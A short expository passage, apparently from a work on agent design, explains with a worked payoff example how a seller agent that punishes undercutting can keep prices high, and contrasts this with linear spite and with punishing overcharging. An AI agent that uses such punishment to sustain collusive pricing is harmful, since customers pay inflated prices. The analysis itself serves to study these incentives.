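An agent that punishes undercutting can keep prices high even if the sellers meet only once. If it would give up $3 to make a price-cutter lose $9, and its rival believes this, the rival expects to earn $11 by undercutting and $12 by keeping its price high. An agent with linear spite instead helps customers here, because it has even more incentive to undercut than a selfish agent does. A designer could also have the agent punish sellers for charging $4, but would first have to define defection as overcharging customers rather than undercutting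 a competitor.
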